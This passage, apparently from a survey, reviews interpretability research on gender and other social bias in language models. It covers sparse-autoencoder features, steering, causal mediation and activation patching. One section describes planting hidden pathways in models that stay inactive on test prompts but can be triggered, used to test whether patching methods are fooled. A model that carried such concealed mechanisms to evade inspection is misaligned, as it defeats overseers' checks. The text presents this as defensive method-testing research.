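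Even a feature with an accurate label may have little influence on the model's answer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a test in which Claude 3 Sonnet had to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The researchers ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The California feature had one of the five largest effects but ranked 97th by activity. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that someone who looks only at the most active features can miss features that strongly affect the answer.

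### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (March 2024). They reported features for several safety-related topics, including bias. The bias features covered both slurs and subtler prejudice. Anthropic's summary for general readers includes a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias in professions.

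A model can have a feature for discussions of bias without being biased. The feature might activate on both an article about the pay gap and a lecture on stereotypes, and even a model with no stereotypes would need something like it to process either text. Templeton and colleagues similarly point out that a model may represent lies, or be capable of lying, without lying. They weren't surprised that these features exist and warned readers not to infer much from this.

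Steering with these features also reportedly changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels. This shows that the features can influence the output, but not that the model relies on them in ordinary use, since some of the demonstrations with other features set those features to five or ten times their highest recorded value. That puts the model in a state that no text in the sample had produced.

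### Two prompts about John and Mary

Public tools now let anyone examine the labelled features of a small model. *Micro-experiment*, an informal forum post, uses one to study how Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 Google model, represents gender. It presents an attribution graph for each of two prompts, "John was a young" and "Mary was a young", which end in "young" to draw out a gendered noun. An attribution graph is a diagram that estimates how much each active feature raised or lowered other features and the output. The most likely nouns were "man", "boy", "lad" and "child" for John, and "woman", "girl", "lady" and "mother" for Mary.

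The author then judged whether each feature that raised the output by at least 1.0 was about gender. Excluding the SAE-style error terms, gender features supplied 73.8% of the activation for "woman" but only 28.8% for "man". In absolute terms, gender features contributed 2.4 times as much to "woman" as to "man".

Steering also changed the output from female to male more easily than the reverse. With the Mary prompt, a factor of −0.1 on the group of female features was enough to change the output from "woman" to "man". With the John prompt, factors of −0.5 and −1.0 on the male features failed to produce a female noun. The author tentatively inferred that the model treats people as male by default, and that female features must be active to change this.

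The author called the post a small informal experiment, was unsure about the choice of measure and asked readers for a better one. The author guessed that the result arose because men appear more often than women in the training text and it is more efficient for a model to treat one gender as the default. When the author steered the male features upwards by 0.5, the model wrote that John is "a young, energetic cat", which is a warning sign about those features.

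Most of the gender features were in the last four to six of the model's 26 layers, where processing tends to be more specific to one language. The author therefore tried prompts in three other languages to see whether the default varied:

| Prompt | Male continuations | Female continuations |
|---|---|---|
| German: "Die Person war ein junger" | 81% | 0% |
| French: "Cette enveloppe contient une lettre de notre" | 16% | 0% |
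| Spanish: "Esa persona era mi" | 16% | 25% |

Readers pointed out that the German prompt rules out "Frau" (woman) grammatically, because "Ein junger" is a masculine form. The 81% also includes "Mensch", which means "human being" and is only grammatically masculine. A reader had already faulted an earlier French prompt for a similar reason, and the author replaced it with the one in the table. The author came to suspect the Spanish prompt too, and advised people to ignore the whole exchange. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had checked the sentences beforehand.

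The English results could have explanations other than a male default. For example, "young man" may be a more common phrase than "young woman", so features for "young" would favour "man" whoever the sentence is about. The author found that features for "young" contributed. The difference in frequency would also explain why "man" appeared in the sentence about Mary once the female features were weaker. Prompts with "tall" or "retired" in place of "young" would help to separate this explanation from a male default.

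The two names also differ in more than gender. A feature that is active on "John" would make "man" a more likely output, but it would not count as a gender feature if its label mentioned only the name. Testing other names would show whether the result holds for men and women in general.

Labelling alone could also produce both findings. If a feature is active on texts about men but the labeller describes those texts as being about "people", the author would have grouped it with the general "people" features. The measured share of gender features behind "man" would then be too low, and steering the male group would leave part of the male signal in place. In that case, the labeller treats men as the default, and the experiment provides little evidence about Gemma.

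*Bias mitigation in language models by steering features* describes a similar attempt to correct a bias with one feature. Slightly raising a feature for masculine pronouns in Llama-3-8B made "he" and "she" almost equally likely in a sentence about a babysitter. Slightly lowering a feature for "she" had a similar effect for a nurse. But making "he" more likely offsets a preference for "she" whatever causes that preference, so the result doesn't identify the source of the bias. The same change might also make the model call an actress "he". The author tried only a few prompts and wrote that substantial claims would require more models, more kinds of bias and a check on the model's overall performance.

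### What happened when Anthropic steered 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested features on benchmarks instead of a few sentences. The researchers chose 29 features from the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model with each in turn. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists all 29. Four are in the gender and sexuality category, including "Gender stereotypes, sexist beliefs" and "Gender bias awareness". Others concern age, disability, politics, neutrality and Asian food.

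The researchers first checked how far they could steer without damaging the model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, accuracy held up reasonably well for steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that, with much the same range for all 29 features. They then measured bias within that range using BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people who differ in age, gender or one of seven other characteristics.

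Raising the feature "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although the label alone might suggest that the score would fall. The age bias score rose by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. Anthropic suggests that the model may have placed too much emphasis on gender, and notes that a label gives a feature's topic but not the direction of its effect.

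An example in the appendix fits this explanation. The researchers asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six completions, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one completion with "she" and added that nursing has historically been female-dominated but that there are also many male nurses. At 12, it produced rambling text about men in elementary school teaching instead of the nurse. Steering with the feature made the model write more about gender in the workplace, which doesn't necessarily make its answers fairer.

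The political features had larger off-target effects. Steering with a feature labelled "Pro-life, anti-abortion" increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature whose label was about immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed that share by only 3.9%. A researcher who relied on the labels to study attitudes to immigration would have chosen the wrong feature.

The most encouraging result came from two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, which tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. However, some BBQ questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. A model that gives this answer more often will usually get a lower bias score, whatever stereotypes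 it has learned, but will make more mistakes on the questions that can be answered. This may partly explain the result for the neutrality feature, which slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ. It is a less likely explanation for the multiple-perspectives feature, which didn't change accuracy.

Anthropic lists several limits. The study covered 29 features out of millions and relied on multiple-choice questions, which provide little evidence about longer answers. It estimated each probability from only ten samples per question, so small effects could be noise. The steering applied to the user's question as well as the model's answer, so it may have changed how the model understood the question. The researchers also didn't compare SAE features with directions computed from labelled examples. Steering with random directions would be another useful comparison, because any large enough change to a model's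 activations can change its answers.

Written instructions, like features, can have off-target effects. When the researchers instructed the model to support unrestricted abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 40.85% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they instructed it to support abortion rights in general.

Ronge and colleagues criticise the test of the safe range because a feature with no effect would also leave MMLU accuracy unchanged. This is a fair point about MMLU, but some of the features did have an effect, changing the political answers by as much as 50% within the same range.

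### Whether another SAE would contain the same feature

If a feature is a real part of the model, a second SAE should find it too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They matched each feature in one SAE with one in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity between their e vectors and that between their v vectors were both at least 0.7.

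Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared only 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. In a comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. An older SAE design gave more consistent results, and larger SAEs agreed less than smaller ones. Many of the unmatched features had accurate labels, so an accurate label does not show that a feature would appear in another SAE.

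The forum post on *Scaling Monosemanticity* made a rougher comparison between two of Anthropic's SAEs. Only seven of the 22 safety-relevant features from the smallest SAE had a counterpart among those reported for the largest. A reader replied that the published lists were probably incomplete and that a proper search would find more.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. Even so, the unstable features in different SAEs covered the same small part of activation space but divided it into different directions.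 For example, one SAE might have separate features for women at work and for insults, while another has features for sexist remarks and for female professions.

A researcher who finds a bias feature can train a second SAE and check whether the feature reappears. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on a single graphics processor to train one for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). If the feature doesn't reappear, its exact boundaries probably come from the SAE and not from the model.

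### Accurate labels on networks that have learned nothing

A feature can also have an accurate label without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations of these randomized models. In many settings, and especially for the larger models, the feature labels scored about as well in fuzzing as labels for features from the trained models. Scores were close to chance only in a control where the same token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

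An SAE can learn a feature for "she" from an untrained network, and the label "female pronouns" will be correct, so a correct label doesn't show that the network learned anything. Probes have the same problem. Trained and untrained networks did differ on one measure, the range of tokens that activate a feature. In trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while in untrained networks they stayed close to one or a few. A feature that responds to many ways of describing workplace sexism would therefore be better evidence of learning than one that responds to "she".

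Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model, by holding some of its parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's answers. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

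### Choosing a feature by its label or by its effect

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models. They sampled 500 concepts at a time from the labels of published SAEs and had GPT-4o mini write texts that contained each concept. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish these from other texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, another model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that lacked the concept scored zero even if it was fluent and relevant.

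Asking the model to include the concept worked better than any form of steering, and fine-tuning came second. The difference in means, the same kind of subtraction that gives the simplest gender directions, was one of the best methods for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task. A researcher who already has sentences about women and men therefore has little reason to search an SAE for a gender feature instead.

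However, AxBench tests a feature together with its label, so a feature that reliably steers towards "coff" will do badly if the test expects coffee. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their label scores with their steering scores. In about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the better label scores was also better at steering, compared with 50% by chance (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30). They then selected features by how much each one changed the model's confidence about the next token, which raised steering scores by 53% compared with the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the correlation between label quality and steering was about zero.

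A feature with a large effect may have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same features in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Those involved in recalling which country a city belongs to had fairly structured effects, but usually along several directions. Those involved in copying words or following rules from the prompt had mostly scattered effects. If gender features behave similarly, the effect of ablating one after "The nurse said that" is a poor guide to its effect in a job reference.

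### Labels as hypotheses

Single features can still be useful. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, though not as a list of the features the model truly uses. Anthropic's researchers compared a label to a variable name, which helps a reader find the relevant part of the code but doesn't guarantee what that part does. Labels used to decide where to look only have to be right often enough to save time.

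*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a search method that avoids some of the errors. The researcher writes several prompts that contain the concept and several that do not, then keeps only the features that are active on every prompt with the concept and on none without it. To look for sexism, she could pair sexist remarks about nurses, engineers and drivers with neutral remarks about the same jobs, which would exclude features that respond only to the profession. She can then estimate each remaining feature's effect on the output by attribution, a quick approximation to ablation. In the Kobe Bryant example, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, while only three of the ten most active features were.

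Studying features can also lead researchers to hypotheses they would be unlikely to test with a probe. Two examples are the link between the anti-abortion feature and answers about immigration, and the effect of the "Gender bias awareness" feature on age bias. Researchers found both by testing every feature on every benchmark, including benchmarks that seemed unrelated to the feature's label.

The lack of a race feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is poor evidence that the model doesn't use race, because SAEs can miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. Three types recovered 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The SAEs found the most frequent features and missed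 almost all the rare ones. A race feature could be one of the rare ones, since a model might use race in only a small fraction of the texts it processes.

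## Locating bias by intervening on components

To find out what a network relies on, a researcher has to change something inside it and see whether the output changes. Much of this work on social bias builds on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that Vig and colleagues applied to GPT-2 in 2020.

The standard example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin. A researcher can run the model on the same prompt with and without the change, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

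### The bias ratio and three effects

Vig and colleagues measured the bias in a single prompt with the ratio

y = p(anti-stereotypical word) / p(stereotypical word)

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", so y, the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", was 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", which raised y to 13.1.

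To see how much of this change passes through one component, write y(a, b) for the ratio when the prompt contains the word a and the component has the activation it would have if the prompt contained b. The three effects are

total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

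The total effect in the example is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6 (93.8 if the two ratios are not rounded first). To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the prompt but holds the component at its old activation, which captures every effect that bypasses the component. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the prompt the same and changes only the component's activation, which is activation patching. The ratios in the table's last two rows are invented.

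| Word in the prompt | Component's activation comes from | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.14 | (baseline) |
| man | man | 13.1 | total: 92.6 |
| man | nurse | 10 | direct: 70.4 |
| nurse | man | 0.28 | indirect: 1.0 |

The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect. Here their sum is well below the total, though it was close for GPT-2's attention heads. Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over all their prompts.

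### What the method found in GPT-2

In their neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version. It was only 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the effect comes from training, not the network's design.

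Patching the most influential 4% of neurons in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Their location is limited evidence of where the bias is, because copying the whole embedding of "man" into the position of "nurse" is the same as replacing "nurse" with "man" in the input, so it must produce the entire effect, whatever the model has learned about nurses.

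The effects of single neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all the neurons changed together. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically, but measuring effects as ratios can produce such a gap even when neurons act independently. If each of 1,000 neurons raises y by 0.5%, regardless of what the others do, the single effects add up to 5. Changing all the neurons together multiplies y by 1.005^1000, an effect of about 146.

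The experiments on attention heads used sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets that test how models resolve pronouns. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" as the stereotypical continuation and "was screaming" as the anti-stereotypical one. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and then patched each head's attention from the pronoun to the earlier words. In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5.

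This result doesn't mean that the other 134 heads are irrelevant. Many heads reduced the effect. If one head has an effect of +10, another +4 and a third −4, the first alone has the same effect as all three together, but the other two are still active.

The concentration in a few heads also appeared in two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet. In BERT, which fills in missing words, it appeared with one way of scoring the continuations but not with another. For neurons, none of the five other models showed quite the same concentration in the earliest layers as GPT-2.

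### Stereotype or stated gender

Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes a word that people associate with women and adds a word that means a male person. A model could give "he" and "she" equal odds after "nurse" but have GPT-2's odds after "man". Its ratio would then rise from 1 to 13.1, a total effect of 12.1. This model has no bias about nurses by the study's definition, yet the method would show a large effect and identify the neurons that carry it. The comparison with random weights can't expose the problem, because a random network has learned neither the association between nurses and women nor the meaning of "man".

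When Vig and colleagues checked their templates with "man" as the subject, "he" was on average 21.9 times as likely as "she", with ratios from 3.0 to 55.4 across the templates. This suggests that a model could get a higher total effect simply by being better at matching pronouns to gendered nouns. They interpret the larger effects in larger models as greater sensitivity to gender bias, but some of the increase in the profession prompts could come from better grammar.

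Some evidence suggests that stereotypes contribute too. The logarithm of the total effect correlated at 0.35 to 0.45, depending on the model, with crowdworkers' ratings of how strongly each profession is linked to a gender. Every stereotypically female profession is replaced with the same word, "man", so differences in effect between these professions within a template must come from the professions themselves. The correlation supports the claim that the model's output associates professions with genders, but it can't show whether the neurons with the largest indirect effects carry the stereotype or the meaning of "man".

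The Winobias comparison isolates stereotypes better because neither "nurse" nor "farmer" specifies a gender. A model without stereotypes about these jobs should barely change its prediction of who was screaming when "she" becomes "he". The effects were also far smaller. GPT-2 small had an average total effect of 0.25 on Winobias and 0.10 on Winogender, compared with 0.07 and 0.05 for random weights. These averages exclude every example with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, leaving 87 of 160 Winobias examples for GPT-2 small. This filtering raises the average for any model. Without it, GPT-2 small's averages fall to 0.115 and 0.02. The heads with the largest effects were much the same across the versions of the data, which is better evidence than the averages for where the effects are located.

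A researcher could separate stereotype from stated gender with two sets of patches, one between "nurse" and "electrician" and one between "actress" and "actor". If the same components mattered in both, they would be gender components that are also involved in the stereotype. This is the more likely result, because Veloso and Schütze found overlap between stereotypical and factual circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

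Search models also have components with several functions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) examined models that rank documents by comparing each document's vector with the query's vector. Patching traced the effect of gendered words on ranking scores to a small set of late attention heads. These heads also carried the signal for whether the document contains the query's terms, so disabling them would probably make search results worse as well as less sensitive to gender.

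### Whether the location stays the same

If a few heads or connections produce a bias, they should be the same ones when the sentence is worded differently. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. They studied edges, which are the connections that carry one component's output to another. The score of an edge is

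| L(with the edge's activation from a corrupted prompt) − L(normal run) |

where L is a measure of bias. A fast approximation estimates this for every edge with two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, so the researchers didn't have to test the edges one by one.

The gender prompts used 320 professions in two templates, as in "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". The nationality prompts used 224 nationalities, as in "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so". The corrupted prompts replaced the nationality with "Emirati" and the profession with "broadcaster", for which the models' predictions were the most gender-neutral. Using "broadcaster" is better than replacing "nurse" with "man" because it removes the stereotype without stating a gender.

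The measure of bias is weaker. For most of the analysis, L was the total probability of male words (or positive words, for nationality) among the ten most likely next words. A model that gives "him" 30% and "her" 30% gets the same score as one that gives "him" 30% and "her" nothing. The score also falls if ablation stops the model from predicting pronouns. Ablating the top-scoring 40% of edges lowered L by more than 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2; the same reduction in GPT-2 Large required ablating 60%. Chandna and colleagues call the bias highly localised, but 40% of a network's edges is a large share, and removing that many could suppress almost any prediction.

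Their comparisons of the top edges are more informative:

| Comparison | Overlap of the top edges |
|---|---|
| Positive and negative bias of the same type | Significant |
| Gender bias, "mistake" and "miracle" sentences | Substantial |
| Nationality bias, with and without "As expected" | Minimal |
| Gender bias and nationality bias | Minimal to none |

Chandna and colleagues infer from the last row that models handle different biases in separate, specialised circuits. But adding "As expected" to a sentence about Afghans also changed most of the edges, even though the bias and the meaning stayed the same. The gender and nationality prompts differ from each other much more than that, in both wording and likely answers, so the lack of overlap may have nothing to do with the type of bias.

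The edges also changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, even though the text is unrelated to the test sentences and the measured bias stayed the same. A list of edges from one version of a model may therefore be out of date after any further training.

Corrupting the top edges usually reduced the bias, but it also lowered performance on other tasks by varying amounts. In GPT-2 Small, corrupting 400 edges lowered nationality bias by 36%, but performance fell by 23% on judging whether sentences are grammatical and by 20% on finding names in text. In GPT-2 Large, the same kind of intervention on the same sentence raised the bias by 9%. In Llama 2, gender bias fell by 29%, with smaller losses of about 6% on both tests.

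### Layers in models that read images

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied mediation analysis to models that answer questions about pictures. They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, and two other models. For each photo of a person at work, they asked a question such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo?", first with the person's actual gender and then with the opposite one, and recorded the model's preference for "yes". They then reran the second question, replacing one layer's activations with a mixture of 40% from the correct-gender run and 60% from the wrong-gender run.

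In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, replacement at the last language layer accounted for 65% of the total effect, and replacement at the vision layers for about 35% each. The percentages don't add up to 100 because the same information passes through one layer after another. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the last language layer accounted for 111%, which is possible when the rest of the model shifts the answer in the opposite direction.

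The total effect in this design is a poor measure of bias. If a photo shows a male nurse, a model should answer "yes" to a question about a male nurse and "no" to one about a female nurse. An accurate model with no stereotypes would therefore have a large total effect. The layers that Zhao and colleagues located may simply be where the model combines the gender in the question with the gender in the picture. To isolate a stereotype, they would have to compare the model's errors for men and women in the same job, for example by checking whether it misses male nurses more often than female ones.

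Their study does give a useful warning that finding where bias arises in a model may not show how to reduce it. They weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 in turn and compared the change in their bias score with each layer's indirect effect. The correlation was 0.33, which is weak and, with only six layers, very uncertain. The layer with the second-largest indirect effect changed the score by 0.003, while vision layers with much smaller indirect effects changed it by 0.16 to 0.18. It isn't clear that the larger changes were improvements. Their formula subtracts the score before the intervention from the score after it, so a positive number should mean more bias, but they describe it as a reduction. They also acknowledge that weakening the vision layers may just have impaired the model's ability to process images.

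Zhao and colleagues found the same dependence on wording that Chandna and colleagues did. In InstructBLIP, the vision layers contributed almost nothing when the question named an occupation and dominated when it didn't. They also report that statistical estimates of the natural indirect effect, made without forcing any activation, were close to zero, although their main tables list non-zero values for this effect. They conclude that their method measures how sensitive the output is to replacing activations, which may differ from the route by which bias normally arises.

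### Three explanations for one pronoun

A model may write "he" for a technician for reasons other than a stereotype. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences in which the possible explanations predict different words. In one example, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", a customer "felt energetic; she had slept deeply", and the model has to fill in the missing pronoun in a third sentence about the technician. The model will choose "they" if it keeps track of who uses which pronoun, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it relies on the stereotype.

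The study tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. It applied distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions in a layer to patch, to six of the smaller ones. Training adjusts a set of directions, called a subspace, until copying the activation along them from one prompt to another changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. The score is the share of cases in which the patched model gives the predicted pronoun.

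They found a subspace for each of the three explanations in every model, with scores at the best layer between 0.60 and 1.00. They then tested each subspace on data designed for the others. Only the subspace for the latest pronoun was distinct. In Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.99 on its own data and 0.00 on the data designed to isolate the stereotype. The subspaces for the stated pronoun and the stereotype were not distinct from each other. In Qwen2.5 7B, the stated-pronoun subspace scored 0.94 on the stereotype data, where the stereotype's own subspace scored 0.81. This is evidence of use, but it counts against selectivity, since the directions that carry the stereotype also carry what the text says about the person.

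The abstract states that a combination of the three explanations accounts for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. The combination predicts a score for each pronoun a:

score(a) = w_G·[a is the stated pronoun] + w_R·[a is the latest pronoun] + w_S·[a is the stereotypical pronoun]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights for the latest and stereotypical pronouns also depend on the pronoun. The reported percentages are Jensen–Shannon similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the predicted and measured probabilities, not the share of answers the formula gets right. High values are easy to reach. If a model gives "he" 60% and the other two pronouns 20% each, guessing one third for each pronoun gives a similarity of about 0.95. The measured probabilities come from patched runs, not ordinary use.

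Removing the stereotype term from the formula lowered the similarity from 0.915 to 0.859 in Qwen2.5 7B but only from 0.970 to 0.967 in Llama 3.1 8B. How much the stereotype matters therefore seems to vary a great deal between models, even on identical sentences.

Trinley and colleagues also looked for attention heads that carry the technician's pronoun to the gap. They identified the heads by patching on 50 examples, then ablated them on 50 others and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random heads. In OLMo 2 1B, ablating the 11 chosen heads lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while ablating 11 random heads lowered it by 0.07. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the chosen heads had no more effect than ablating random ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating a single head that favoured the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90.

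This is close to the pattern that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as strong evidence for a circuit, in which patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it and the effect holds on new examples. But the result is about pronouns in general. Trinley and colleagues assume that the same heads carry the stated pronoun and the stereotype. In their example, the technician's stated pronoun is "he", which is also the stereotypical one, so heads that carry either would pass the test.

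### Patches that create a new route

A patch can produce the expected answer through a route that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three internal values and combines them into an output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

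The output always equals x, and the network computes it from h₃. h₁ also encodes x but does not affect the output. A nonzero h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is 0 for every input.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 would produce, even though the patch left h₃ unchanged. The patch used the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is normally zero. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores x in that direction.

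Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. One test sentence mentions Mary and then John, and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model completes with "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name came first, both in the neurons of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 neurons contribute little to this task. The table shows how far each patch moved the log-odds between the names. At 0% the log-odds don't change, and at 100% the names are equally likely on average.

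| What the researchers patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later computation" means the three heads that copy the name. A single direction in the neurons appeared to matter, but replacing all the neurons, including that direction, made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They don't reject the method, because the direction in the residual stream passed every comparison. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every component writes to, and checking more than the final answer.

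Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so a genuine direction will usually include some of this variation, and a test that penalises such variation will reject good explanations. Their counterexample uses the same small network. The genuine direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the genuine direction fails the test.

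However, that calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length, while the patching formula requires a length of one. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction in h. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in larger networks, where the general argument may still apply.

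Wu and colleagues' stronger point is that the suspicious patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer alone, because three like it would together be enough to change it. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual knowledge, for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may not work for any other fact, so they ask researchers to train on many examples and test on new ones. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues obtained a direction that changed the answer in 70% of cases.

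Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, later measured how easily such searches go wrong by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but an unusual activation can trigger them. The researchers switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them. One task was to predict "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with pathways whose effects were visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task came mostly through the pathways. All these searches were in the residual stream, so searching there does not fully prevent this error.

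Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones is an obvious check, but it failed on the gender task. Distance to the nearest natural activations was worse than guessing at identifying the successful patches that relied on a planted pathway (AUC of 0.21 to 0.46). These patches tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine patches were. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) had found, in Liu and Chen's summary, that common interventions routinely produce activations unlike any natural ones, sometimes harmlessly.

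Liu and Chen had more success with a check on neurons later in the network. They held each one within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This identified the false successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when single neurons left their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

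The researchers also applied the check to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test on singular and plural verbs, but in that test the researchers had barred the search from using the genuine directions. False pathways therefore seem rare in ordinary patching, but they could be more common than these results suggest, because the check often misses those that keep every neuron within its normal range.

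## Removing a bias without removing knowledge of gender

A patch that works through the model's normal route still shows only that a component contributes to a stereotype. The same component may carry facts about gender, as Trinley and colleagues found for the directions behind the technician's pronoun. To support a selectivity claim, researchers have to remove the component and show that the stereotype weakens while the model still handles gender correctly where it is legitimately relevant.

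### What a removal experiment has to show

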